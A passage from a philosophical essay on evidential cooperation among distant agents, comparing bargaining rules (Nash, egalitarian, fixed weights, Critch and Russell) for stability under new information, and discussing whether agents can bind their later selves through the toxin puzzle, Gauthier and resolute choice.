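With half the machines making vanilla, giving is worthwhile only if *r* is at least 0.42 times *s*. If giving makes like-minded agents ten percentage points more likely to give but mirrored agents only two points more likely, it isn't worthwhile, and adding a billion more pairs doesn't change that.

A better answer to DiGiovanni is that agents can sometimes help each other a lot while giving up little. In Oesterheld's example, an agent who cares about suffering gives up 1 unit to provide others with 100. If agents with other values have equally good opportunities to help her and are as numerous as her own kind, *r* only has to be a hundredth of *s* for helping them to be worthwhile. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on how the ratio of *s* to *r* compares with the ratio of a favour's benefit to the helper's sacrifice. An agent who came to believe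 DiGiovanni could reasonably keep doing the favours that require little sacrifice and drop the rest.

Oesterheld thinks that an agent's cooperation will rarely make agents with other values less likely to cooperate, because very few agents would do the opposite of what similar reasoning recommends. He also shows that if cooperating counts as 1 and not cooperating as 0, the average covariance between pairs of *n* agents can't be lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is almost zero when *n* is large, while it can be as high as 1/4. This rules out widespread negative correlation among large numbers of agents, but not the pattern that would hurt a compromise most. Suppose half the agents have one set of values and half another, with decisions that always match within each half and are always opposite across the two. The average covariance is then exactly at the lower limit. This pattern seems unlikely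 because of Oesterheld's point about how agents reason, and the limit gives no further reason to doubt it.

### Disagreeing about the strength of a correlation

News about correlations is global, because it bears on every decision an agent makes under the compromise. An agent can also get it without astronomical observations, since an argument or an afternoon's thought can change someone's mind about whether their choices are evidence about a stranger's. Treutlein's assumption covers only news about an agent's empirical situation, and he sets aside the question of how to tell whether two agents' decisions depend on each other. An agent could therefore satisfy his assumption completely and still want to leave the compromise after reading a paper on decision theory.

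Such disagreements are hard to settle by observation. Suppose two members of a group want to know whether a distant agent will help them if they help others. One puts the probability at 80 percent if they help and 20 percent if they don't, and the other puts it at 50 percent either way. They can't test their estimates for the choice they don't make, and because the agent is out of reach, they can't test their estimates for the choice they do make either. The most they can do is compare their methods of reasoning on questions whose answers they can check, and trust whichever method has done better. They also can't investigate the distant agent too closely, because if they found out what it will do, their own choice would no longer be evidence about it, as happened with the postal worker's prediction.

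Agents on different sides of a compromise may disagree in the same way, which can affect its terms. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* (evidential cooperation in large worlds) looks for a joint policy that each participant expects to benefit from because following it seems to make the others more likely to do their part. Finding one requires estimating how much influence the others think they have.

In the cake example, suppose half the machines make vanilla and agents in the same position always choose alike. The strawberry lovers think that their giving raises the chance that the vanilla lovers give by 0.6, while the vanilla lovers think their own influence is only 0.3. If every agent with its less-liked flavour gives, the vanilla lovers lose 1 for every 0.72 they expect to gain, so they won't join. They would join if they had to give only seven times in ten, since they would then lose 0.7. The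 strawberry lovers would still give every time and would expect to gain slightly more than 1 for each 1 they lose. The vanilla lovers get better terms only because they doubt their influence more. If their estimate then fell to 0.25, no frequency of giving would satisfy both kinds, even though the machines and the agents' tastes had not changed.

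## Does a fair bargain have the same terms before and after the news?

News can change what agents would agree to even when none of them has made a mistake. How much it changes depends on the rule they use to set the terms. Some rules lead to the same plan whether the parties settle before or after the news, but most of the rules that economists regard as fair don't.

### Fixed weights

Suppose the parties have a common prior, meaning that before learning anything they all assign the same probabilities to what they might learn. They also fix the weights λ in the compromise utility function. A plan π prescribes a joint act π(*s*) for each possible piece of news *s*, and its value before the news is

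$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,E[u_i;\pi] \;=\; \sum_s P(s)\,\Bigl[\sum_i \lambda_i\,E[u_i \mid s,\pi(s)]\Bigr].$$

Each act π(*s*) appears in only one of the square brackets. A plan that maximises the total must therefore maximise the bracket for every piece of news that could arrive, since otherwise the parties could raise the total by changing the act for that news. They would maximise the same bracket for *s* if they waited, learned *s* and then applied the same weights, so the early plan is still the best one after the news.

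In the cake machine example, under equal weights, whoever likes the flavour better should get all the cake on both day one and day two.

The proof assumes that what happens after *s* depends only on the act chosen for *s*, so it doesn't cover cases where others respond to the policy itself. The proof also shows only that the plan still maximises the weighted sum. Agent 1 gets nothing from a vanilla machine, and if it cares only about its own cake, it would prefer different weights.

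### The Nash bargaining solution

The weights have to come from somewhere, and the best-known way to find them is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Let *F* be the set of utility combinations the parties can reach and *d* the disagreement point. The solution is the combination that maximises the product of everyone's gains,

$$\max_{x \in F,\; x \ge d}\; (x_1-d_1)(x_2-d_2)\cdots(x_n-d_n).$$

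Nash derived this rule from four conditions. The parties should choose a plan that can't be improved for one of them without making another worse off. Their choice shouldn't depend on how they are labeled or on the scale used to measure each party's utility. If some of the rejected options disappear, they should still choose the same plan, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Treutlein thinks simple conditions like these matter especially to agents who can't communicate, because an agent who looks for a plausible rule and finds this one has some reason to think similar agents will find it too.

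He also likes the economist Terje Lensberg's alternative to the last condition. Under the Nash solution, if some players' payoffs are held fixed and the others renegotiate among themselves, the others end up with the same payoffs as before. This does not guarantee the same terms after news, because news can change what everyone stands to gain.

This follows from the weights that the rule implies. A small increase in one party's utility raises the product by a proportion equal to the increase divided by that party's gain, so at the best plan each party's utility has a weight of one over its gain. Under the earlier plan for Alice and Bob, she gains about 1.31 and he gains about 0.68. Dividing her gain by his gives the weight of 1.92 on his utility relative to hers. If the parties expect different gains tomorrow, they will calculate different weights then.

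On day one of the cake example, both agents can expect 1.5 without a compromise. Their positions are symmetrical and the highest total is 4.4, so the product of their gains is largest when each expects 2.2. On day two, with a vanilla machine, the disagreement point is 1 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. The swap gives them 1.2 and 2.4, so the product of their gains is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If either agent kept its own cake one time in ten, the product would fall to 0.048. The swap is therefore the Nash solution on day two, and it is worth an average of 1.8 to each agent over the two flavours. The implied weights are 2 to 1 in agent 1's favour with a vanilla machine and 2 to 1 in agent 2's favour with a strawberry machine.

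Three other rules behave similarly. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes each party's gain proportional to the largest gain that party could get. The relative utilitarian solution rescales each utility function to run from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at that party's best outcome, then maximises the sum. The egalitarian solution gives both parties the largest possible equal gain, measured in whatever units their utilities come in.

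| Rule | Each agent's expectation if they settle on day one | Agents 1 and 2 if they settle on day two and the machine makes vanilla | Average over both flavours if they settle on day two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 2.2 | 0 and 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Nash | 2.2 | 1.2 and 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.2 | 1.2 and 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Relative utilitarian | 2.2 | 1.2 and 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Egalitarian | 2.2 | 1.26 and 2.26 | 1.76 |

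Although the rule is unstable here, the plan it picks on day one can still be stable. That plan maximises a weighted sum with particular weights, so the proof for fixed weights applies to it. The agents could use the Nash solution once, on day one, to find the weights and then keep them whatever they learn. Treutlein's one-off assumption amounts to this.

Applying the Nash solution on day one can also resolve a disagreement about timing. When the chance of vanilla was 75 percent, agent 2 preferred waiting to the early terms that doubled the weight on agent 1's utility. Both agents prefer the day-one Nash solution to waiting. It gives agent 1 all the cake if the machine makes strawberry. If the machine makes vanilla, agent 1 always sends its cakes across and agent 2 does so six times in ten. Under these terms, agent 1's expected utility is 1.64 and agent 2's is 2.40, compared with 1.5 and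 2.1 if they wait and apply the same rule on day two.

### Rules under which planning ahead never hurts

Settling early with the Nash solution doesn't always benefit both parties. Suppose Ruth and Tom care only about their own money, value each extra dollar equally, and get nothing unless they agree. A coin toss will decide whether they have $10 to divide as they like (heads) or $4 that only Ruth can use (tails). If they bargain after the toss, the Nash solution gives them $5 each for heads and gives Ruth the $4 for tails, so on average she gets $4.50 and he gets $2.50. If they bargain before the toss, they can expect $7 between them, and the product of their expected gains is largest when each expects $3.50. Tom therefore gets $7 of the $10 if the coin lands heads, to make up for Ruth getting all $4 if it lands tails. Ruth would rather wait for the toss, because settling early lowers her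 expected gain from $4.50 to $3.50.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, worked out which rules avoid this. Say that with probability *p* the parties will face a set *S* of possible utilities, and otherwise a set *T*. If they plan before they know which, they choose from the set of expected utilities *pS* + (1 − *p*)*T*. A rule *f* is linear if

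$$f\bigl(pS+(1-p)T\bigr) = p\,f(S) + (1-p)\,f(T),$$

so that everyone expects the same whether they settle before or after the news. A rule is concave if the left side is at least as large as the right for every party, so that planning ahead never hurts anyone.

Myerson proved the converse of the result above: a linear rule that is efficient, meaning it leaves no gains unused, must maximise a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights. So fixed-weight rules are the only efficient rules that always give the same terms before and after the news. He also proved that an efficient concave rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives must either use fixed weights or be egalitarian.

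The egalitarian rule is concave because parties who plan early can adopt the same plans they would choose after each piece of news. If those plans give them equal gains after every piece of news, they also give them equal expected gains beforehand, and the rule selects the largest equal gain available. But the rule isn't linear. In the cake example, both agents prefer settling on day one to waiting, 2.2 to 1.76, yet with a vanilla machine agent 1 would get nothing from the day-one agreement and 1.26 from fresh terms. So all parties can have a reason to agree early even if some of them later have no reason to keep the agreement.

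Both kinds of rule also need more information than Nash's does, because they depend on the units of utility. Scaling up agent 1's utility function makes a weighted sum favour it more, but makes the egalitarian rule favour it less, because its small gains then count as large ones. Agents who will never meet have no agreed unit. They can derive one from their situation, as the relative utilitarian rule does, but the news can change that unit.

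Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution*, shows how stable a rule can be if it ignores the units of utility. He keeps Nash's other conditions but replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with a condition he calls weak linearity, and obtains the relative utilitarian solution. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, interprets weak linearity as a form of consistency over time: an arbitrator's plans for each situation that might arise should add up to the solution for the situation as a whole. The condition holds only with restrictions, though, since the relative utilitarian weights in the cake example change from 1:1 to 2:1.

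Peitler criticises the Nash solution with a simpler case. An arbitrator has one indivisible item to give to one of two people. Under the Nash solution, the arbitrator should toss a fair coin, because the toss ranks above giving the item to either person outright. But the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, so it can't exceed both. And an arbitrator who applied the rule again after the coin landed would have to toss it again.

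Many people would say the toss is fair because it gives both a chance, and that this matters more than consistency. Peitler answers that people may value being treated alike in public, that a toss is a natural way to break a tie, and that it protects against a biased arbitrator. An arbitrator can recognise these reasons without preferring a secret toss to both outcomes. His answer seems stronger for agents in distant parts of the universe, who can't watch one another's procedures. It won't satisfy someone who thinks having had a real chance matters in itself, even if nobody sees the toss.

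### Agreeing before the uncertainty resolves

Perles and Maschler's *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game* (1981) starts from the same problem. The utilities in a bargain are often expectations about uncertain events, so the set of options changes as the parties learn more, and a party may profit by delaying. The paper constructs a rule for two parties under which both always prefer agreeing immediately to waiting.

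When the parties can trade utility at a constant rate, the rule gives the midpoint between each party's best efficient outcome. Before the coin toss, Ruth's best outcome is $7 for her and nothing for Tom. Tom's best is $5 for him and $2 for her, since the money from tails can only go to her. The midpoint is $4.50 for Ruth and $2.50 for Tom, which is what they would get on average by waiting, so Ruth no longer has a reason to delay.

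In return, the rule gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives. If Ruth and Tom have $10 to divide, they get $5 each. If Tom's share is then capped at $5, the midpoint moves to $7.50 for Ruth and $2.50 for Tom, although the even split is still available. The rule also doesn't extend to larger groups, so it can't set the terms for a universe full of partners. *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982) proves that its axioms contradict one another once there are three parties.

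The parties may also know what they can achieve together but be unsure what they will get if they don't agree, which is called the disagreement point. *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Thomson and Chun, 1990) studies this case. *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) explains the central condition in this line of work, disagreement point concavity. It requires that parties who expect to learn the disagreement point be at least as happy to settle now, using its expected value, as to wait.

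Sometimes the Nash solution meets this condition exactly. Suppose two people have $10 to share. If talks fail, the second person will have nothing, and the first will have either $4 or nothing, with equal probability. If they wait to find out which, they get $7 and $3 when the first person would have $4, and $5 each when he would have nothing, which averages to $6 and $4. If they settle now, using the expected disagreement point of $2 and nothing, they also get $6 and $4.

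This works because every dollar one party gives up goes to the other. Suppose instead that they can reach (0, 9), (6, 6), (9, 0) and everything on the straight lines between neighbouring points. Without a deal, the first party will have either 5 or nothing, with equal probability. If they wait to learn which, they agree on (7, 4) or (6, 6) respectively, so the first party expects 6.5. If they settle at once, they choose (6, 6), and the first party gets half a unit less than it would expect from waiting.

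Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, uses conditions of this type to characterise a family of rules that includes the Nash and egalitarian solutions. He needs further conditions to single out its members. Bossert and Peters get a narrower result by assuming that each party judges a rule by its smallest possible gain. An efficient rule must then move everyone's gains in the same direction when the disagreement point changes, as the egalitarian rule does. They also show that if each party looked only at its largest possible gain, no rule would be efficient.

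Fixed weights don't depend on the disagreement point. This makes them stable, but they can leave agent 1 with nothing when it could have had 1 on its own. The standard bargaining solutions do depend on the disagreement point, and *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) notes that under all of them, a player's share rises or stays the same when that player's disagreement utility rises.

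For distant agents, even the disagreement point is hard to identify, because they never hold talks that could fail. Treutlein considers two candidates. In one, everyone pursues their own goals. In the other, called the threat point, everyone chooses what they would do without a deal so as to improve their bargaining position. He doubts that threats matter among agents who can't make them, but leaves the question open. If an agent came to think the threat point was the right disagreement point, it would calculate new terms without having learned anything about the universe.

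### Parties who start from different beliefs

So far everyone has agreed on how likely each piece of news was. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) drop this assumption. Both consider two parties, such as companies or states, that jointly build a machine to act for them. The parties have different goals and priors, and each knows what the other believes. They want a policy that no change could improve for one party without making it worse for the other, with each party judging the policy by its own beliefs.

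Any such policy maximises a sum of the two expected utilities with some weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. We can split up this sum by the news *s* as before, except that each party now has its own probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$:

$$\sum_s \Bigl[\,w_1P_1(s)\,E_1[u_1 \mid s,\pi(s)] \;+\; w_2P_2(s)\,E_2[u_2 \mid s,\pi(s)]\,\Bigr].$$

After the news *s*, the machine has to maximise the bracket for *s*, in which the weights are $w_1P_1(s)$ and $w_2P_2(s)$. Each is a party's original weight multiplied by the probability that party gave to *s*. If the priors are the same, both weights change by the same factor and their ratio stays fixed, which is the earlier result.

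Suppose the original weights are equal, and the first party gives some event a probability of 0.9 while the second gives it 0.5. If the event happens, the machine's new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, or 9:5. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.5, or 1:5. If the parties again assign 0.9 and 0.5 to a second event, and both events happen, the ratio becomes 81:25. This calculation resembles how a scientist updates the probabilities of two rival theories, and Critch and Russell use the resemblance in their proof. But the machine evaluates each party's goals by that party's own beliefs throughout, without deciding which party is right.

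Suppose the machine has 14 units of a resource to divide, and each party's utility is the logarithm of what it receives. The best shares are then proportional to the weights, so the 9:5 ratio gives the parties 9 and 5 units if the event happens. If it doesn't, the policy gives them about 2.3 and 11.7. By their own estimates, their expected utilities are 2.06 and 2.03. An even split of seven units would give each 1.95.

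If the event happens, the second party has five units and may complain that the deal was for equal weights. The deal did set equal weights, but for the whole policy, and the 9:5 ratio follows from them. The second party would have had 11.7 units if the event hadn't happened, so going back to seven each now would be like refusing to pay a lost bet after being ready to collect on a won one. Keeping the ratio at 1:1 would therefore revise the original compromise, which requires the change to 9:5.

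In an example from Critch and Russell, a robot divides a cake between its two owners, who each get a utility of 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Neither cares about the colour, but the first is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and the second is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to the first owner when it is red and to the second when it is green, the owners are literally betting on its colour. Each expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from an even split. The robot can't arrive at this policy by applying fixed weights to the owners' utilities after it sees the cake, and every policy it can arrive at that way is worse for at least one owner.

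Someone who thinks red and green are equally likely would value the bet at 15 to each owner and the even split at 20. Both owners expect to profit from the bet only because they disagree, and at least one of them is badly wrong about the colour. This is a serious reason to doubt that a good compromise should always include such bets, even if everyone would agree to them. An owner might also become less sure after seeing how confident the other is. Critch and Russell assume that the parties have already made this adjustment and still disagree.

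The owners of a robot can write down their predictions before it starts work. Agents in distant parts of the universe would have to infer what the others believed before the news and apply the right factor to each party. If they made a mistake, an honest attempt to carry out the deal could look like an attempt to revise it.

### When Treutlein's agents make their bargain

Treutlein avoids these bets by assuming a common prior over types. His agents disagree later only because each has learned its own type. He calls relaxing the common-prior assumption an important area for future work.

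The bargain takes place after each agent has learned its type, so an agent judges a plan by what its own type can expect. To choose a plan, Treutlein adapts the version of the Nash solution that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed in 1972 for parties with incomplete information. It maximises the product of the types' gains, with each gain raised to the power of the type's prior probability,

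$$\max_x\; \prod_t\,(x_t-d_t)^{p(t)} .$$

The gains $x_t - d_t$ come from beliefs that agents hold after learning their type, while the exponents *p*(*t*) are probabilities from before.

One way to understand the exponents is to imagine a product with one factor for every agent. If three quarters of the agents belong to one type, three quarters of the factors are the same, and grouping them gives that type an exponent of three quarters. In a related example from Treutlein, three players divide one unit of utility, and two of them share a utility function, so whatever one of the two gains, the other gains as well. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the pair only half a unit, which he thinks is wrong. The Nash solution maximises *x*²(1 − *x*), where *x* is the pair's share, and gives them two thirds.

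The prior probabilities also solve a problem of coordination. Say that agents of the first type think 10 percent of the others belong to the second type, while agents of the second type think 30 percent belong to the first. If each used its own beliefs as exponents, the first type would use 90 and 10 percent and the second would use 30 and 70. They would arrive at different plans and waste some of the possible gains. With a common prior, they can instead work back to shared numbers. The probability that two given agents are of the first and second type, in that order, is the same as the probability of the reverse order, so

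$$p(1)\,p(2 \mid 1) = p(2)\,p(1 \mid 2).$$

The first type must therefore be three times as common as the second in the prior, and everyone can use exponents of 75 and 25 percent. Without a common prior, such exponents may not exist. With three types, for instance, the ratios that agents calculate for each pair may be inconsistent.

Agents can use prior probabilities and still not reach the bargain they would have made before learning anything, as the cake example shows. Agent 1 with a vanilla machine and agent 1 with a strawberry machine count as two types, each with a prior probability of one half, and the same goes for agent 2. Nothing the agents do with a vanilla machine affects what they get from a strawberry one, so the product splits into a separate part for each flavour. Each part is the Nash problem of day two, which the agents solve by swapping. They average 1.8, even though the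 exponents are the probabilities from day one. To get 2.2, agent 1 would have to accept a loss in one of its two types, but this rule lets no type end up below its disagreement point.

Economists disagree about what is fair to one agent across two possible situations. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* rejects the plan with the highest expected total because it is unfair between the possible types of the same player. Agent 1 would make the same complaint if it had a vanilla machine. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, extends the Nash solution differently. One of his axioms requires a solution to depend only on the products of probabilities and utilities, so probabilities no longer count as separate weights. But both Myerson's solution and Harsanyi and Selten's generally select inefficient outcomes when the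 disagreement point is private information. The 2022 paper concludes that there is still no good solution for parties with incomplete information and a limited ability to commit themselves.

Treutlein's agents are in much the same position, unless they can bind themselves. His model also doesn't specify how much an agent knows when it bargains. A type includes an agent's circumstances, so an agent that keeps learning about them would count as a new type each time it bargained again. Before the buttons arrive, agent 1 loves strawberry and doesn't know which machine it has. The same rule that gives it 1.2 with a vanilla machine would have given it an expected 2.2 the day before.

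## Can an agent bind its later self?

If the machine makes vanilla, the day-one terms require agent 1 to press a button that leaves it with nothing. Treutlein finds his one-off assumption plausible for agents who can bind themselves. Such agents would each expect 2.2 from the cake machine, instead of 1.8 from fresh terms, so on day one agent 1 has good reason to look for a way to control what it does on day two.

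### Ropes, fines and rewiring

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, but he knew their song would make him want to steer onto the rocks. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged to be untied. The philosopher Jon Elster named a 1979 book after this story. Agent 1 could bind its later self in a similar way, with a device that detects the flavour and presses the right button before agent 1 can interfere.

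An agent can also leave an option open but arrange a penalty for taking it. With a vanilla machine, agent 1 gets 1 by backing out alone, or 1.2 if agent 2 also moves to fresh terms. A fine worth more than 1.2 would keep agent 1 to the day-one terms, and if the fine works, agent 1 never pays it. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) lists some ways for a person to do this. She could make a promise to someone who will never release her from it, sign a contract that gives everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she fails, or hire a hitman to kill her if she does. Each of these depends on somebody finding out what she did and acting on it.

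The agent could also change how it makes decisions. Kavka mentions hiring a hypnotist, and a computer program might be able to edit its own code. If agent 1 came to care about the sum of both agents' utilities instead of its own cake, it would have no reason to back out on day two.

Ropes and fines are better suited to binding an agent to a single press of a button than to a long compromise. Someone enforcing a fine would have to judge whether the agent gave every participant's utility the agreed weight in situations that nobody foresaw. A new decision procedure would carry over to such situations, but so would any mistake the agent made in writing it, and the agent might no longer want to correct that mistake.

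### Binding without witnesses

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how giving up options can strengthen a bargainer's position. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, which may deter an enemy who sees the fire. If the enemy doesn't see it, the army loses its escape route without deterring an attack.

Distant partners can't see anything an agent does, so the agent doesn't have to prove that it is bound. Its commitment only has to hold its own later choices in place, and a secret commitment does this as well as a public one. The commitment doesn't even have to be very reliable. Suppose each cake agent's commitment holds with probability *h*, and that a losing agent whose commitment fails sends itself a cake. On day one each agent then expects

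$$\tfrac12\bigl[(1-h)\cdot 1\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[4.4\,h + 2\,(1-h)\bigr] = 1.5 + 0.7\,h .$$

This is more than the 1.8 from fresh terms whenever *h* is above about 43 percent. But half of the calculation concerns the other agent's commitment, which agent 1 can't inspect. Agent 1 has to assume that an agent who thinks the same way has bound itself equally well.

### The toxin puzzle

An agent that can't bind itself with ropes, fines or hypnosis has to rely on resolve. Kavka devised a puzzle that casts doubt on whether resolve can be enough.

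A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check her intention. The money will reach her account hours before the time for drinking, and she can keep it even if she changes her mind and doesn't drink.

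| | She drinks the toxin | She doesn't drink it |
|---|---|---|
| She intended to at midnight | A million dollars and a day's illness | A million dollars |
| She didn't intend to | A day's illness | Nothing |

She would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But once the money has arrived, drinking will only make her ill, so she expects not to drink. If she still expects this at midnight, she doesn't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that. She also can't plan to form the intention and drop it afterwards, because that is a plan not to drink. The contract also forbids her from using fines, hypnotists or deliberate forgetting.

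In desperation she thinks of Newcomb's problem and looks for evidence that earlier winners always went on to drink. Her nephew, a private investigator, finds that nobody has received the offer before.

Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, any more than they can believe whatever they like. An intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act itself. The money gives the woman a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. Agent 1 has a similar difficulty on day one. It would gain by intending to give away its cakes if the machine makes vanilla, but it can already see that it will then have no reason to give them away.

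Even if the woman drinks the toxin, she ends up far better off than if she had never formed the intention, whereas Agent 1 with a vanilla machine ends up worse off than if it had never joined the compromise.

### Plans that were worth making

David Gauthier thinks the woman should drink. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts with a story about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better harvesting together than alone. But once she has helped him, returning the help will only take up his time. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care about her. She knows all this, so she leaves him to harvest alone. He could win her help by sincerely assuring her that he will return it, but he can't sincerely assure her of this when he expects to have good reason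 not to do it.

On the orthodox view, this is just bad luck for rational farmers with no reason to care about the future. Gauthier answers that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. He argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by how well a person's life goes when she uses it, including the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it recommends. A farmer who deliberates in a way that lets him keep his assurances gets help with his harvest. This makes his way of deliberating rational, and it makes returning the help rational too, even though by then he would do better to leave for Florida.

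The same reasoning applies to the toxin. Gauthier points out that it would be rational to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into one's mouth in the morning, if this were the only way to get the million. Deciding to drink it achieves the same result without the couch. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

But Gauthier gave up the view that a person should carry out every commitment that was rational to make, because of cases in which the agent turns out to be unlucky. Suppose the farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone. If he and his neighbour help each other, he has an 80 percent chance of getting 8 and a 20 percent chance of getting 0. He expects 6.4 from mutual help, so he has reason to offer an assurance. If he then finds that returning the help will leave him with 0, he can see that the assurance made his life worse,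 and Gauthier no longer thinks he has to honour it.

With this exception, lucky farmers lose the deal too. The neighbour gets 9 if she doesn't help, 10 if she helps and the farmer returns the help, and 0 if she helps and he doesn't. If he will return it only when he is lucky, she expects 8 from helping, which is less than 9, so she refuses.

Agent 1 with a vanilla machine is in the position of the unlucky farmer, so on Gauthier's account it may back out of the day-one terms. The agents could still bind themselves to less ambitious terms that leave even the loser slightly better off than no compromise. If agent 1 has a vanilla machine, it would always send its cakes across, and agent 2 would send its own a little more than five times in six. Agent 1 would then expect just over 1 and agent 2 about 2.73, so on day one each would expect about 1.87. This is slightly better than waiting for the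 Nash terms but well below 2.2.

Threats usually fail Gauthier's test for the same reason. In another of his stories, a farmer threatens to let a shared lane fall into ruin unless his neighbour helps maintain it. If she ignores him and he carries out the threat, he ends up with a ruined lane. Had he made no threat, he would have maintained the lane alone.

Gauthier allows more if a commitment belongs to a general policy. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. Suppose agent 1 expects a hundred cake machines, half of them vanilla. Keeping the day-one terms throughout is worth 220 to it, compared with 150 without a compromise, so getting a vanilla machine is no reason to give up the policy. It should keep to the terms as long as it expects the share of vanilla machines to stay within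 the earlier limit of 70.6 percent. A single loss that outweighed everything it gained from the policy would still release it from the commitment.

An agent that cares about its values everywhere in a large universe can accept local bad luck as one bad result of a policy that still works overall. But if it learns that the compromise works against its values nearly everywhere, the policy as a whole has failed, and Gauthier's account no longer gives it a reason to keep to the compromise.

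### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed a theory of resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it. A sophisticated agent, by contrast, predicts what it will want later and considers only plans it expects to carry out. If agent 1 were sophisticated, it would reject the day-one terms because it would foresee backing out. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), McClennen objects that standard theory allows rules to serve only as maxims, so people who follow the theory have to settle for second best.

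*McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that a resolute agent must be able to defend her plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it, so she isn't simply obeying her earlier self. Her defence is that planning ahead saves scarce resources that she values at both times. This works well for the farmer, who has his harvest in by the time he returns the help. It works less well for agent 1, which on day two values its own cake but gets none under the plan. If more machines are coming, agent 1 can defend the plan by citing them, but with only one machine it has to appeal to a benefit it could have had with a different flavour.

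Bermúdez, in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, objects more generally that resolute choice is appealing from one perspective, but the agent has to act from another. Seen from day one, the resolute pair is clearly better off than the sophisticated one. But agent 1 already knows the flavour when it presses the button, and its better expectations on day one don't explain why it should ignore that knowledge.

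### Would the agent regret it later?

People often break their resolutions even when they get no bad news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes people who prefer a large later reward to a small earlier one until the small one is close. Say a person values a reward at its size divided by one plus the number of days until she gets it. Ten days before she can get $50, she values it at about 4.5 and a $100 reward three days later at about 7.1, so she prefers to wait for the $100. When the $50 is available at once, she values it at 50 and the $100 at only 25, so she prefers the $50. Someone with preferences like these can plan for years to save for retirement but spend each contribution as it comes due.

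Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, asks how it could be rational to resist a temporary preference like this. His example is a person who has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine at dinner because she wants to work afterward. In the middle of dinner, she values a second glass, just this once, more than keeping to her policy. Bratman thinks people have reason to keep to their earlier plans by default, because settled plans help them coordinate their lives. But a person's present evaluation normally overrides this default, since otherwise she would be worshipping her own policies. The diner has an additional reason to refuse the wine, because she knows that tomorrow she will be glad if she refused it and will regret it if she didn't.

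Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, splits this test into two conditions. At the end of the plan, the agent would be glad if she had kept to it and would regret not having done so. The toxin drinker seems to fail both. By evening she will have her million whether or not she drank the toxin, and if she didn't drink it, she is unlikely to regret having avoided the illness. Agent 1 fails them too. The diner's temptation passes after dinner, but the machine still makes vanilla on day three and agent 1 still cares about its own cake, so it will have no reason to be glad that it gave its cakes away.

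Holton also attributes to Bratman the principle that an agent shouldn't form an intention if she already believes she ought to revise it when the time comes. So if the test of regret allows agent 1 to back out on day two, agent 1 can't rationally resolve on day one to keep to the terms.

Bratman also has an argument that doesn't depend on regret. The diner's one-glass policy organises her life over time, while her wish for a second glass concerns only the present moment, so the policy has a better claim to represent what she stands for. Agent 1 can't easily use this argument, because its desire for cake comes from lasting tastes it had before it joined the compromise. An agent who had built her life around the compromise for decades could use it more plausibly.

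The test of regret may also be too strict. In one of Holton's cases, Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara, and promises himself to whichever of them he is with. It would clearly be rational for him to choose one and keep to his choice. But he won't regret breaking his commitment if he is naturally contented, or be glad he kept it if he is naturally discontented. His temperament seems a poor reason to say he needn't keep his commitment. Someone could say the same about agent 1, but this wouldn't yet give agent 1 a positive reason to give up its cake.

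### Making oneself irrational

An agent might bind itself without settling whether keeping the plan is rational. In Gauthier's article, an imagined objector, who Gauthier says might be Derek Parfit, accepts that the farmer would benefit from believing he has good reason to return the help, but insists that the belief is false. On this view, it is rational for the farmer to convince himself, but still irrational for him to help later.

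Gauthier finds no contradiction in this, but he thinks that if we can explain rationality without making it self-defeating, we should. He also rejects an analogy between beliefs and actions that makes the objector's view attractive. A belief is true or false however we formed it, so a false belief can be useful. The objector assumes that each action can likewise be judged on its own, by whether it makes the rest of the agent's life go best. Gauthier sees no reason to accept this standard, because the agent's aim concerns her whole life.

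The objector can fairly reply that Gauthier's account is partly self-defeating too. It allows the unlucky farmer to break his word, so he can't offer an assurance that would have been worth 1.4 to him on average. Gauthier acknowledges that no way of reasoning makes an agent's life go best as judged from every point in time.

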